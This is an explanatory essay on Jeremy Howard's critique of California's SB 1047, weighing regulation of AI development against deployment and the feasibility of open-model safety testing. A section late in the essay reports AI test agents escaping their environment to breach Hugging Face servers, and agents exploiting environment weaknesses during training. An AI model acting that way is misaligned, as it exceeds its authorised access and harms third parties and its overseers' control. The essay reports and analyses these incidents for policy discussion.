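# Jeremy Howard's objection that SB 1047 regulates AI development instead of deployment

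## What SB 1047 required and what Howard objected to

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies that train the most expensive artificial intelligence models to take precautions against mass casualties and very large economic damage. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February. Both houses passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill's "sponsors", which in California means the outside groups that promote a bill, were three advocacy organisations: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators.

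Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that the bill placed legal duties on the development of models, when any harm comes from their use.

### Models and systems

The dispute depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model consists of weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and the code that runs them. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which include 0.0005 and -0.0016. The code, under 300 lines in Llama's case, multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the input and returns more numbers. A system is a running application or service that connects one or more models to inputs, outputs and users. ChatGPT, for example, was a system that passed a user's question to a model, GPT-4o, and displayed the answer.

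Training sets a model's weights, which start out random. The computer runs text through the model, compares the output with the word that came next, adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to that word, and repeats. Fine-tuning is the same procedure starting from the weights of an existing model. It usually takes far less computation; Howard puts the original, general-purpose training at more than 99 per cent of the total. An open model, which Howard calls "open source", is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify.

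### The duties, stage by stage

The bill applied only to a "covered model", defined mainly by the amount of computation used to train it. Most duties fell on the developer, meaning whoever trained the model, and were aimed at preventing "critical harms": mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), imposed duties at three points.

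Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers. It had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that described the protections, the tests for dangerous abilities, how those tests accounted for later changes to the model, and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state Attorney General.

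The developer could then train and test the model. Before using it for any other purpose, or making it available to customers or the public, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

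From January 2026, the developer also had to hire an independent auditor each year. It had to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The theft of a model's weights counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Other parts of the bill protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify their customers, and planned a public cluster called CalCompute.

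### Three versions of the bill

The California Legislature had amended the bill eight times by 3 July 2024 and amended it again in August, so some objections apply to one version but not another. The section numbers in Howard's April letter match the California Legislature's text of 16 April. The June column below follows the amendments in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June.

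| | 16 April | 18 June | Final, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations in training, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing cost | As in June |
| Danger to guard against | "Hazardous capability" | Unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm | Unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm |
| Standard for the safety protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
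| Exemption for models judged safe | Limited duty exemption | None | None |
| Bar on starting risky training | Yes | No | No |
| Who becomes responsible after fine-tuning | Always the original developer | The fine-tuner, from 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The fine-tuner, from 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, able to reset the compute threshold from 2027 | No Division; another state agency resets the compute threshold |
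| Largest penalties for developers | 10% of development cost, then 30% | As in April | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent risk |

The committee estimated that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was about ten times the computation used to train any model then in existence. The April text had a second test, which covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained at that scale in 2024. As training methods improved, that test would have applied to steadily smaller and cheaper models. The June text dropped it. The new Division could change the compute threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million floor.

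A "hazardous capability" was a model's ability to enable a critical harm that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The limited duty exemption freed a developer from most of the other duties if it could "reasonably exclude" such a capability. The developer could make this determination before training, when the model did not yet exist. The April text let a developer train without the exemption if it met the other duties, so the California Chamber of Commerce overstated the problem when it called the arrangement a catch-22 that made training impossible. The committee nevertheless found the arrangement confusing and abolished it.

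The "reasonable assurance" standard had worried developers, although the California Legislature's text of 5 June already specified that it did not mean full or practical certainty. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary test in negligence law. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains it as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in that situation. The August amendments limited penalties, but the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction against a violation that had harmed nobody.

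### The letter of April 2024

Howard runs Answer.AI, a research and development lab, and wrote fastai, a widely used software library for training models. He also co-wrote *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, which introduced the approach of training a general language model and then fine-tuning it.

Howard sent his comments to the bill's authors on 29 April 2024, as a personal submission rather than for his company. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, he called the bill's intent commendable but predicted that it would backfire. He argued that open development lets more experts find and fix safety problems, while control by a few large companies creates single points of failure.

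Four of his objections concerned open source. He thought the definition of a covered model was so broad that it could include low-risk open models and "inadvertently criminalize" well-meaning developers. His concern about breadth had some basis in the April text because of the performance test. The claim about criminalization had little basis, since the penalties were civil and the bill exposed developers to criminal liability only if they certified something false under penalty of perjury.

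Howard also objected that models are dual use, meaning people can use them for good or harm. He argued that a model's maker cannot ensure that nobody uses it harmfully, just as the maker of a word processor cannot ensure that nobody writes something harmful with it. If the law made such makers liable, he argued, only big businesses with legal teams would build general-purpose tools.

He also objected to the burden of shutdowns, reporting and "covered guidance", the bill's name for official guidance and industry best practice. The legislature greatly weakened the guidance requirement, from implementing all covered guidance in the April text to considering it in the final text. He also feared that legal risk and bureaucracy would discourage people from working in the open, which would make safety problems harder to spot.

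Howard also objected that fees, audits and lawyers would keep startups out of the market, that researchers would avoid promising work for fear of triggering the bill, and that talented people would leave California. From June onwards, the objection about startups was hard to sustain as a claim about direct costs, since a company that spends over $100 million on computing for one model is not a small business. A startup that builds on a larger company's open model could still lose out if that company stopped releasing it, but that concern depends on whether open models could comply with the bill.

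The letter closed with four alternatives to the bill. Three were for California to support open-source development, promote shared standards and safety research, and pay for AI expertise inside government. The other, "Focus on Usage, Not Development", is central to Howard's argument. He wanted rules for the use of AI in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, and none on building models.

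### Where "usage, not development" came from

Howard had made this case nine months earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay published on 10 July 2023 (Howard, 2023). He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, a white paper many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. The white paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, enforced either by a supervisory authority that could punish non-compliance or by licences for deployment and potentially for development. Howard preferred to regulate risky applications and leave open-source models alone, an idea he credited to the policy analyst Alex Engler.

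Howard distinguishes usage from development. Usage is putting a model to work as part of a system, especially a high-risk one such as a medical system, and development is training the model. He argues that a trained model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and returns numbers, and that it affects nothing until somebody connects it to something, so training cannot be a harmful act. Because a general-purpose model can be used for any purpose, nobody can ensure that the model itself is safe; people can only try to make particular uses of it safe. He therefore thinks the law should treat models like most tools and hold the people who misuse them liable. He also proposes disclosure rules for AI connected to sensitive infrastructure, with safety checks and audits in advance for some connections.

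The white paper argued that capabilities are hard to predict, so rules that do not require enough testing before deployment may miss severe risks. Howard called that a non sequitur, since a model cannot cause harm without being used. His objection does not address the passage he quoted, which was about testing before deployment. Someone can agree that an unused model is harmless and still want it tested before its owner deploys it or gives copies to others. Part of the problem is that Howard defined "development" as training, but much of his essay defends the freedom to give trained models away, which is a separate act.

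In his essay of 17 June 2024, Howard replaced his earlier terms "development" and "usage" with "release" and "deployment", which he presented as clearer names for the same things. He used "release" to mean making a model's weights and code available to others, free or for money. He used "deployment" to mean creating and running a system that uses them, whether inside the company that trained the model or for outside customers. He complained, correctly, that SB 1047 used both words without defining either.

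That is about right for usage and deployment, but swapping "development" for "release" changes the claim. OpenAI trained and deployed GPT-4o without releasing its weights, so a law on training would bind OpenAI but a law on release would not. Howard relied on this distinction in June, when he wrote that rules on release would fall on open developers and leave the big closed companies untouched.

Howard also objected to the bill's requirement that developers have a shutdown capability before training started. He thought this made no sense for a model that was still just a list of numbers and not yet doing anything. His one exception was a developer connecting a half-trained model to outside systems to evaluate it, which could cause harm. But he counted that as deployment, so he thought a law covering internal deployment would address it without separate rules for training.

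Two days later he added a point about drafting. The bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a "machine-based system" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. In *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047*, Howard (2024) reported that the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the wording came from AB 2885, a bill to standardise the term "artificial intelligence" across California law, and that all the definitions behind it described systems. He concluded that SB 1047 as written covered no large models at all, and that replacing "model" with "system" would fix it. The history is useful, but his conclusion goes too far, because the same section measured a covered model by its training computation and the bill placed duties on developers before any system existed. The committee's amendments applied the definition to "artificial intelligence" in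 general and left the duties on models.

### How far the bill regulated development

Howard's objection closely fits the April text. Section 22603(b), which he singled out in his letter as overly burdensome, listed ten duties for developers before training. The ninth regulated development in the strictest sense by prohibiting developers from beginning training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. The same item was in the 5 June text, the version in print when Howard wrote his second critique.

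The committee's June amendments then removed the ban on starting risky training and tightened the rule on using and releasing models. The older text had only told developers to "refrain" from putting a dangerous model into commercial, public or widespread use. The committee thought that word might only require developers to try, so it replaced it with a flat prohibition on use and release. The final text still imposed eight duties before training, and the safety protocol still had to reflect a duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a dangerous model. But a developer that had met those duties could train any model it liked, and the only outright ban was on using or releasing a dangerous one.

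The claim that the bill regulated development instead of deployment is less accurate, because the bill also covered the developer's own deployment, including internal use beyond training and testing. Howard argued in June that the law should treat internal and external deployment alike. The bill did not cover deployment by anyone else. The April definition of "developer" excluded end users and companies that build applications on other people's models, and the final definition included only those who train a covered model or fine-tune one at great expense. A hospital that built a diagnostic service on a covered model would have had no safety duties under SB 1047. The Chamber of Commerce made a similar complaint to the committee, that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications".

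The disagreement is at least as much about who should carry the duty as about when it should begin. These questions are nearly the same for a closed model, because the company that trains it also runs it and can change its safeguards later. They are separate for an open model, because SB 1047 required the developer to judge the risk before releasing the weights, including the risk from what other people might do with their copies.

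## Can an open model be shown to be safe before release?

Howard argues that no developer can guarantee that a model is safe, because a model is a general-purpose tool that people can use for harm as well as good, and anyone who has its weights can change its behaviour quickly and cheaply. Much of his case against SB 1047 depends on this claim. He concludes that a law requiring developers to show safety before release would stop them from releasing open models above its size threshold, leaving only closed commercial models at the frontier.

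Howard called the third step "a basic mathematical necessity" and did not think anyone in the technical AI community disagreed with it. The step is true if a guarantee means certainty about everything people might do with a model. SB 1047 set a weaker standard for a much narrower set of harms, so the dispute is largely about how much weaker it was and whether an open model could meet it.

### Models as general-purpose tools

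Howard used the example of a word processor in his April letter and added pen and paper in June. He argued that nobody can ensure a pen is never used to write a blackmail note, and that pen and paper can help design a cancer drug or a weapon of mass destruction. He also listed technologies that authorities once tried to restrict. In 1501, Pope Alexander VI required printers to get the church's permission, and in the 1990s the US government proposed a chip that would have given it a back door into encrypted communications. Howard said that laws against particular abuses, such as libel and hacking, worked better, and that almost nobody would now ban the technologies themselves.

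This history leaves out dual-use goods that governments control before anyone misuses them, such as enriched uranium and dangerous pathogens. Few people regard those controls as a mistake, because these goods add much more than pens do to what a malicious person could already do. A word processor adds almost nothing to a blackmailer's abilities, but a model that could guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon would add a great deal to that person's.

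The final text of SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A word processor would easily pass that test, so the analogy between models and word processors works only if models add as little as word processors do. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer can change from one model to the next.

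### How little fine-tuning it takes

Howard's evidence for the second step is Qwen 2 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba tuned a chat version to follow Chinese government rules on content. When the researcher Leonard Lin asked it about Taiwan, it answered that Taiwan had never been a country. It also called the Uyghur detention camps a lie. Other developers then fine-tuned Qwen 2 for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time to make a model called Dolphin. Dolphin described Taiwan as a sovereign state whose status is disputed, and gave an estimate of a million or more people detained in the camps.

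The version of the bill at the time held the original developer responsible until someone else had added more than 25 per cent of the original training computation. If Qwen 2 had been a covered model, Alibaba would have been responsible for Dolphin.

The example shows less than Howard claims. He mentions later in his essay that Dolphin's makers started from Qwen 2's base model, which has had only the general training, so they had no chat tuning to undo. Political answers are also easy to change. Qwen 2 had probably learned both accounts of the camps from its training text, and fine-tuning affected which one it repeated. Teaching a model to do something it cannot do is usually much harder. But if a model picks up a dangerous ability in its general training, and the developer only teaches it to refuse requests, the example applies in full.

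The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had the same worry. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). According to leaked figures that the committee thought were in the right range, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the bill made the original developer responsible for the model even after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computation. The committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible."

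Its remedy was to let the regulator change the fine-tuning threshold starting in 2027, as evidence came in. The August amendments largely ruled this out by adding a fixed floor of $10 million. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents the floor as a protection for small developers, since no agency could lower it. The floor also meant that only the original developer could ever have duties under the bill for a fine-tune costing less than $10 million.

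The final text has a gap here too. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, excludes models like Dolphin. This looks like a drafting slip, because elsewhere the text requires developers to test for the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that includes both fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

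### Did the bill cover base models?

In June, Howard claimed that the bill covered almost no large models. The bill defined a model as a "machine-based system" whose outputs can influence an environment, and he argued that a base model does not meet this definition because it only predicts missing words. A fine-tuned model might meet it, but its makers would usually have done too little training of their own to reach the compute threshold.

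This is hard to reconcile with his April complaint that the definition of a covered model was "extremely broad". The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis shows that the wording about machine-based systems was already in the bill that spring. Howard's June essay partly resolves the conflict. He thought the bill would cover almost nothing if courts read it literally, but would block all large open models if they read it as Wiener intended.

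Howard's claim about base models also conflicts with the rest of his argument. The definition required only that a model's outputs be able to influence an environment. Howard describes base models as general-purpose computation devices with nearly unlimited uses, and the outputs of such a device can plainly influence an environment.

The final text removed most of the difficulty because it didn't separately define "artificial intelligence model." Whether a model was covered still depended on the scale of its training, and the text defined a "model weight" as a number that training adjusts. A court would probably have had little trouble applying this to a base model.

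### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue more carefully for a similar conclusion. One of their examples is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email looks like any other urgent message from work, and the malicious part is the linked page, which isn't shown to the model. So a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse to write ordinary ones. They think biology is similar, because most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary questions about synthetic biology. They conclude that defences should mostly be placed where attacks arrive, in tools such as email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

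This is a good argument against expecting a model to recognise bad intentions, but it has less bearing on whether a developer can find out, before release, how much a model would help an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to measure what new abilities the latest models give attackers. They think it is pointless to ask whether people can misuse a model, since they always can. They would prefer outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that finds its model is good at hacking may be unable to prevent misuse, and so has a reason not to look. SB 1047 required a similar assessment, but it left the testing to developers and had outside auditors check their compliance.

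Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions. They think developers should train models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful regardless of how it is used.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe accepts several of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their general claim. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that choosing between them takes skill and careful thought. Narayanan and Kapoor concede exceptions to their claim, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest.

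Howard writes that models are neither safe nor unsafe, but some safety properties could belong to the model itself. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, even after skilled people have retrained it and given it tools, that remains true in any system someone builds with it.

### What the bill asked developers to show

Supporters replied that the bill never required proof of safety. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote that a developer whose tests revealed a catastrophic risk would have to take reasonable steps to "mitigate (not eliminate)" it. A developer whose tests found no sign of extremely hazardous capabilities would be "in the clear". Even the bill's standard at that time, "reasonable assurance", did not require certainty.

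Under the bill's later standard of reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those for similarly powerful models, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks. The bill did not specify whether an open developer's protocol should be compared with those of closed companies, which can monitor their users and cut off access.

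The rule on release also became weaker. The June version prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "can" cause or enable a critical harm. In the final text, the risk had to be that the model "will" cause or materially enable one.

A developer would have been liable for someone else's misuse of its model only if the developer had violated the bill, for example by failing to take reasonable care, and its creation, storage, use or release of the model had caused or materially enabled the harm. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway.

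These replies refute the claim that the bill would have banned all large open models, but they do not help a developer whose model has a dangerous ability that cheap fine-tuning can bring out. Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* interpreted an earlier version as accepting the ordinary safety training that teaches chatbots to refuse some requests, provided it was enough to prevent critical harms. That training often would not be enough for an open model, because people can remove it, and the bill required developers to take such changes into account. Without a better safeguard, the developer could not lawfully have released the weights. Howard is right about this case, but it counts against the bill only if someone should be able to release such a model, and a supporter can say the bill was meant to prevent that.

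Wiener's assurances to open-source developers mostly concerned easier cases. He wrote that almost all of them would face no requirements, and that even the next generation of frontier models probably would not have the hazardous capabilities. At a town hall, he said that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. That did not answer Howard and the committee's point that an insignificant amount of fine-tuning could make a model hazardous.

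The open-source organisations Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) still objected in a letter to Wiener on 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs a widely used site for sharing them. They also used the word-processor analogy, with a ransom note in place of blackmail. They considered the bill's definition of "reasonable assurance" too open-ended, and doubted that a developer acting in good faith could identify tests that would give such assurance, especially about versions modified by other people.

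The amendments a week later addressed some of these concerns. Developers no longer had to identify tests "sufficient" to provide reasonable assurance, only a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk, though the procedure still had to cover derivatives. When the bill went to Newsom, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned again of serious harm to open source and asked the governor to pursue alternatives.

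### Shutting down released copies

Another objection was that nobody can shut down an open model once other people have copies. In August 2024, House Science Committee Democrats told Wiener that kill switches would "decimate" the ecosystems around AI models, because no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off at any time. That worry is reasonable for closed models, which their developers can already turn off, but it does not apply to open models that people have downloaded.

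Wiener wrote in May that the shutdown duty ended once a developer released a model openly. The text at the time contained an exclusion, but the Chamber of Commerce complained, with some justification, that it was hard to interpret. The committee simplified the exclusion in June and explained that developers could put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware, so downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. The final text limited the duty to copies the developer controlled.

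One other provision could have affected copies of an open model held by other people. It would have required companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's training or running of models if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. This could have affected someone who ran an open model on a huge rented cluster, but not someone who ran it on their own machine.

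### Evidence from recent open models

Howard wrote that developers can install safeguards in a system but have no equivalent for a model. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risks from open models, explains that the owner of a closed model can surround it with filters, but anyone who downloads an open model can discard them. An open model's safeguards therefore have to be in its weights, where further training can erode them. Developers have since tried testing models without safeguards, on the assumption that the safeguards will fail, and keeping dangerous knowledge out of models in the first place.

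OpenAI used the first approach before it released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss, as a capable attacker might, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They then compared it with other models on tests of dangerous abilities. The retrained model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

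OpenAI's test is close to what SB 1047 asked for, and it shows that a developer can produce evidence about an open model's safety without controlling what people do with the model. But OpenAI was judging its own model, and in only two areas. Attackers may find better methods later, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights. The test also clears only models that remain fairly harmless after retraining. A much more capable model would fail, and its developer would need another safeguard or have to keep the weights private.

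In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach, with EleutherAI among the organisations involved. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models did much worse on tests of that knowledge and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

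Those 300 million tokens were about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion in the original training, a slightly larger share than the 0.03 per cent used to fine-tune Dolphin. The study is therefore real evidence against Howard's claim that a few hours of fine-tuning can entirely change any model's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that a model could be shown to be safe up to the bill's threshold, which made the original developer responsible for fine-tuning hundreds of times larger as a share of training. The models were also small. By a standard estimate, training each one took about one four-thousandth of the computation that defined a covered model. The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

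The study covered only biological threats. Filtering may be less useful against hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill that a developer cannot remove without spoiling the model.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in the automated search for software vulnerabilities, but someone has to repeat that assessment as models improve. Under SB 1047, a developer could have cited filtering as evidence of reasonable care, but would still have had to decide whether the model's remaining capabilities posed an unreasonable risk.

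## Are rules on deployment safer than limits on release?

Howard proposed putting the duties on whoever runs a system instead of asking developers to judge models. In his April 2024 letter, he asked for rules on high-risk uses such as healthcare. In June he proposed keeping SB 1047's approach but replacing "covered model" with "covered system". A system would be covered if the total computation used to create all its models, including fine-tuned and merged ones, exceeded the threshold. His definition included systems that a company runs only for itself. He wanted careful testing of running systems, and thought they should generally include human oversight and a way to appeal decisions.

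The April version depends on a system's purpose, while the June version depends on the size of its models. Howard's examples of harm fit the April version better. In his June essay, he mentions Robodebt, an Australian scheme whose algorithm wrongly cut thousands of people off from social services. Many harmful models, as he points out, are small and simple, so a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss them.

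The June version would also apply to many more companies than SB 1047. According to the sponsors' FAQ, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, companies that build applications should expect "little or no new duties". Under Howard's definition, a startup that built a homework app on a large enough model would be running a covered system. The startup might find its safety assessment easy, but it would still have to do one, even though the proposal is meant to spare small businesses.

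### Four cases

Suppose a hospital uses a model to suggest diagnoses. Howard's April rules would apply directly, and his June rules would apply if the model were large enough. SB 1047 would have put no safety duties on the hospital, and a missed cancer would not have counted as a "critical harm" under the bill. Howard's approach is clearly better here, but a legislature can regulate both uses and models. Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature. One, AB 2930, would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' impact.

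Suppose a criminal group downloads an open model and uses it to plan cyberattacks. Howard points out that using AI to commit a crime is already illegal, so a law on deployment would add another prohibition for a group that is already breaking the law. SB 1047 would have applied earlier, by prohibiting the developer from releasing the weights if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would help only if the developer's tests found the danger and the group could not download a similar model from someone else.

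Howard's April rules would cover a laboratory that runs an unreleased model internally only if the use fell in a high-risk area. His June rules would cover it, as SB 1047 would have, but SB 1047 would have let a developer train and test a model before assessing its risks. The June rules don't have this gap, because Howard counts connecting a half-trained model to outside systems as deployment.

Howard's proposal to regulate deployment deals poorly with stolen weights, because the company has not released them and the thief will ignore the rules. A law on systems could require a company to secure the applications it runs, but it would not cover weights in storage, which are not a system. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect the weights from before training began. Protection against theft is the clearest advantage of regulating development, and it places little burden on open-source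 developers, who only have to guard the weights until they choose to publish them.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI said the agents broke in because they were trying to complete hacking tests. Two models took part, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. On 27 June a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test.

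The breach supports Howard's view that the law should treat internal and external deployment alike. A law that covered only release would not have applied, because OpenAI had not released the research model's weights. SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. But it did not require the main risk assessment during testing, and the damage Axios described was far less than $500 million.

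OpenAI's findings about training are harder to fit with Howard's argument. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. In 2024 Howard described training as a calculation that adjusts a list of numbers. Companies now also train models by having them do tasks on computers, so a model can do damage during training. Howard could call this deployment, as he did with evaluation. But then a law on deployment would cover much of what companies do to develop a model, and it would make sense to require a shutdown capability before training starts, a requirement he had dismissed.

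### Bad actors

On 17 June 2024 Howard wrote that regulating only deployment would not make anyone less safe. Two days later he conceded that it "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm". It would stop only well-meaning people from causing harm by accident. That concession is large because two of the main dangers SB 1047 covers, weapons of mass destruction and attacks on infrastructure, usually involve someone who means to do harm.

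Howard concluded that society has to choose whether to allow the release of large models. Effectively banning release would leave only employees of big technology companies with direct access to the models, while allowing it would give more power to both "good guys" and "bad guys". He called this a question of values, about whether to concentrate power or distribute it, and complained that no politician he knew of had faced it.

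Howard is right that there is a trade-off, but developers have options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them entirely. They can give outside researchers access to the weights without publishing them, or delay release while others prepare defences. SB 1047 would have allowed the release of any model that did not pose an unreasonable risk.

The main objection to regulating only use is that it cannot work once a dangerous capability is public. The state can punish people afterwards, which does not undo a mass-casualty attack, or it can try to prevent misuse by monitoring what everyone does with their computers. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), an article that Wiener's office helped to place, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio gave the example of an open model that people were using to produce child sexual abuse images on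 a massive scale. The developer's terms prohibited this, but "now the model is released and we can never go back". Bengio argued that lawmakers could not wait for the release of much more capable models before acting. He also thought that a democratic process should weigh the risks and benefits of release, so that the most reckless company did not decide for everyone.

The 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but argued that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years and that it would be irresponsible to be unprepared.

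In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, the policy writer Dean Ball replied that this argument depends on some doubtful assumptions. One is that models will go suddenly from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe. Another is that nobody will control these models, because they start out open, closed companies control them badly, open developers quickly copy them, or a malicious group builds its own.

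Two of those routes look more plausible now than in 2024. OpenAI lost control of its agents, and Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. Open developers follow closed ones quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

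Ball's point about leaps is stronger, since gradual progress would give lawmakers some warning. But they would have to act before open developers caught up with closed ones. Wiener published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, and the legislature passed the bill almost a year later. If a legislature waited for a closed model to show a dangerous ability and then took that long to pass a law, it would probably be too late to affect the first open model with the same ability.

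### Defences elsewhere and rules for applications

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, so that they work against attacks made with anyone's model, including a foreign or stolen one. *AI safety is not a model property* also points out that information is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. An attacker still has to obtain materials, grow the organism without killing it or getting infected, and spread it. Controls on those steps would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

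They also want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. This deployment rule would catch criminals who rent access to a model from a hosting company, but not those who run one on their own machines. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society.

Whether such defences are enough depends on how fast people can put them in place. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled hackers could already work backwards from a fix to the flaw, so the model mostly makes this faster and cheaper. Mozilla can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, but it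 is much harder to update a city's water system or immunise people against a new virus.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng also argued for regulating applications. An electric motor is a technology, and it becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make only tiny, useless motors. Ng would rather set safety rules for blenders and ban some kinds of munitions.

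Regulating applications works well for products that a company builds and sells, which is where Howard's April proposal is strongest. It works less well when making the application takes almost no effort. Turning a motor into a guided bomb requires explosives, guidance equipment and a lot of skill, and governments can control the explosives. If a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself, an attacker who has downloaded it needs to add little more than instructions. A law on applications may then have no manufacturer to regulate.

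### Do open models make AI safer?

Howard also claims that restricting open models would make AI less safe, partly because open development lets more people find and fix problems. He points out that nearly every server on the internet runs open-source software, including the code that protects secure connections. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face quoted Wiener himself calling open source "a critical driver of innovation and security" in software.

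The comparison with software is weaker than it looks. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a list of weights. The training data would help, but none of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Fixes also spread differently, because most users of open-source software want the repaired version, while attackers keep the old copy of a model when someone makes a new version that refuses to help with attacks.

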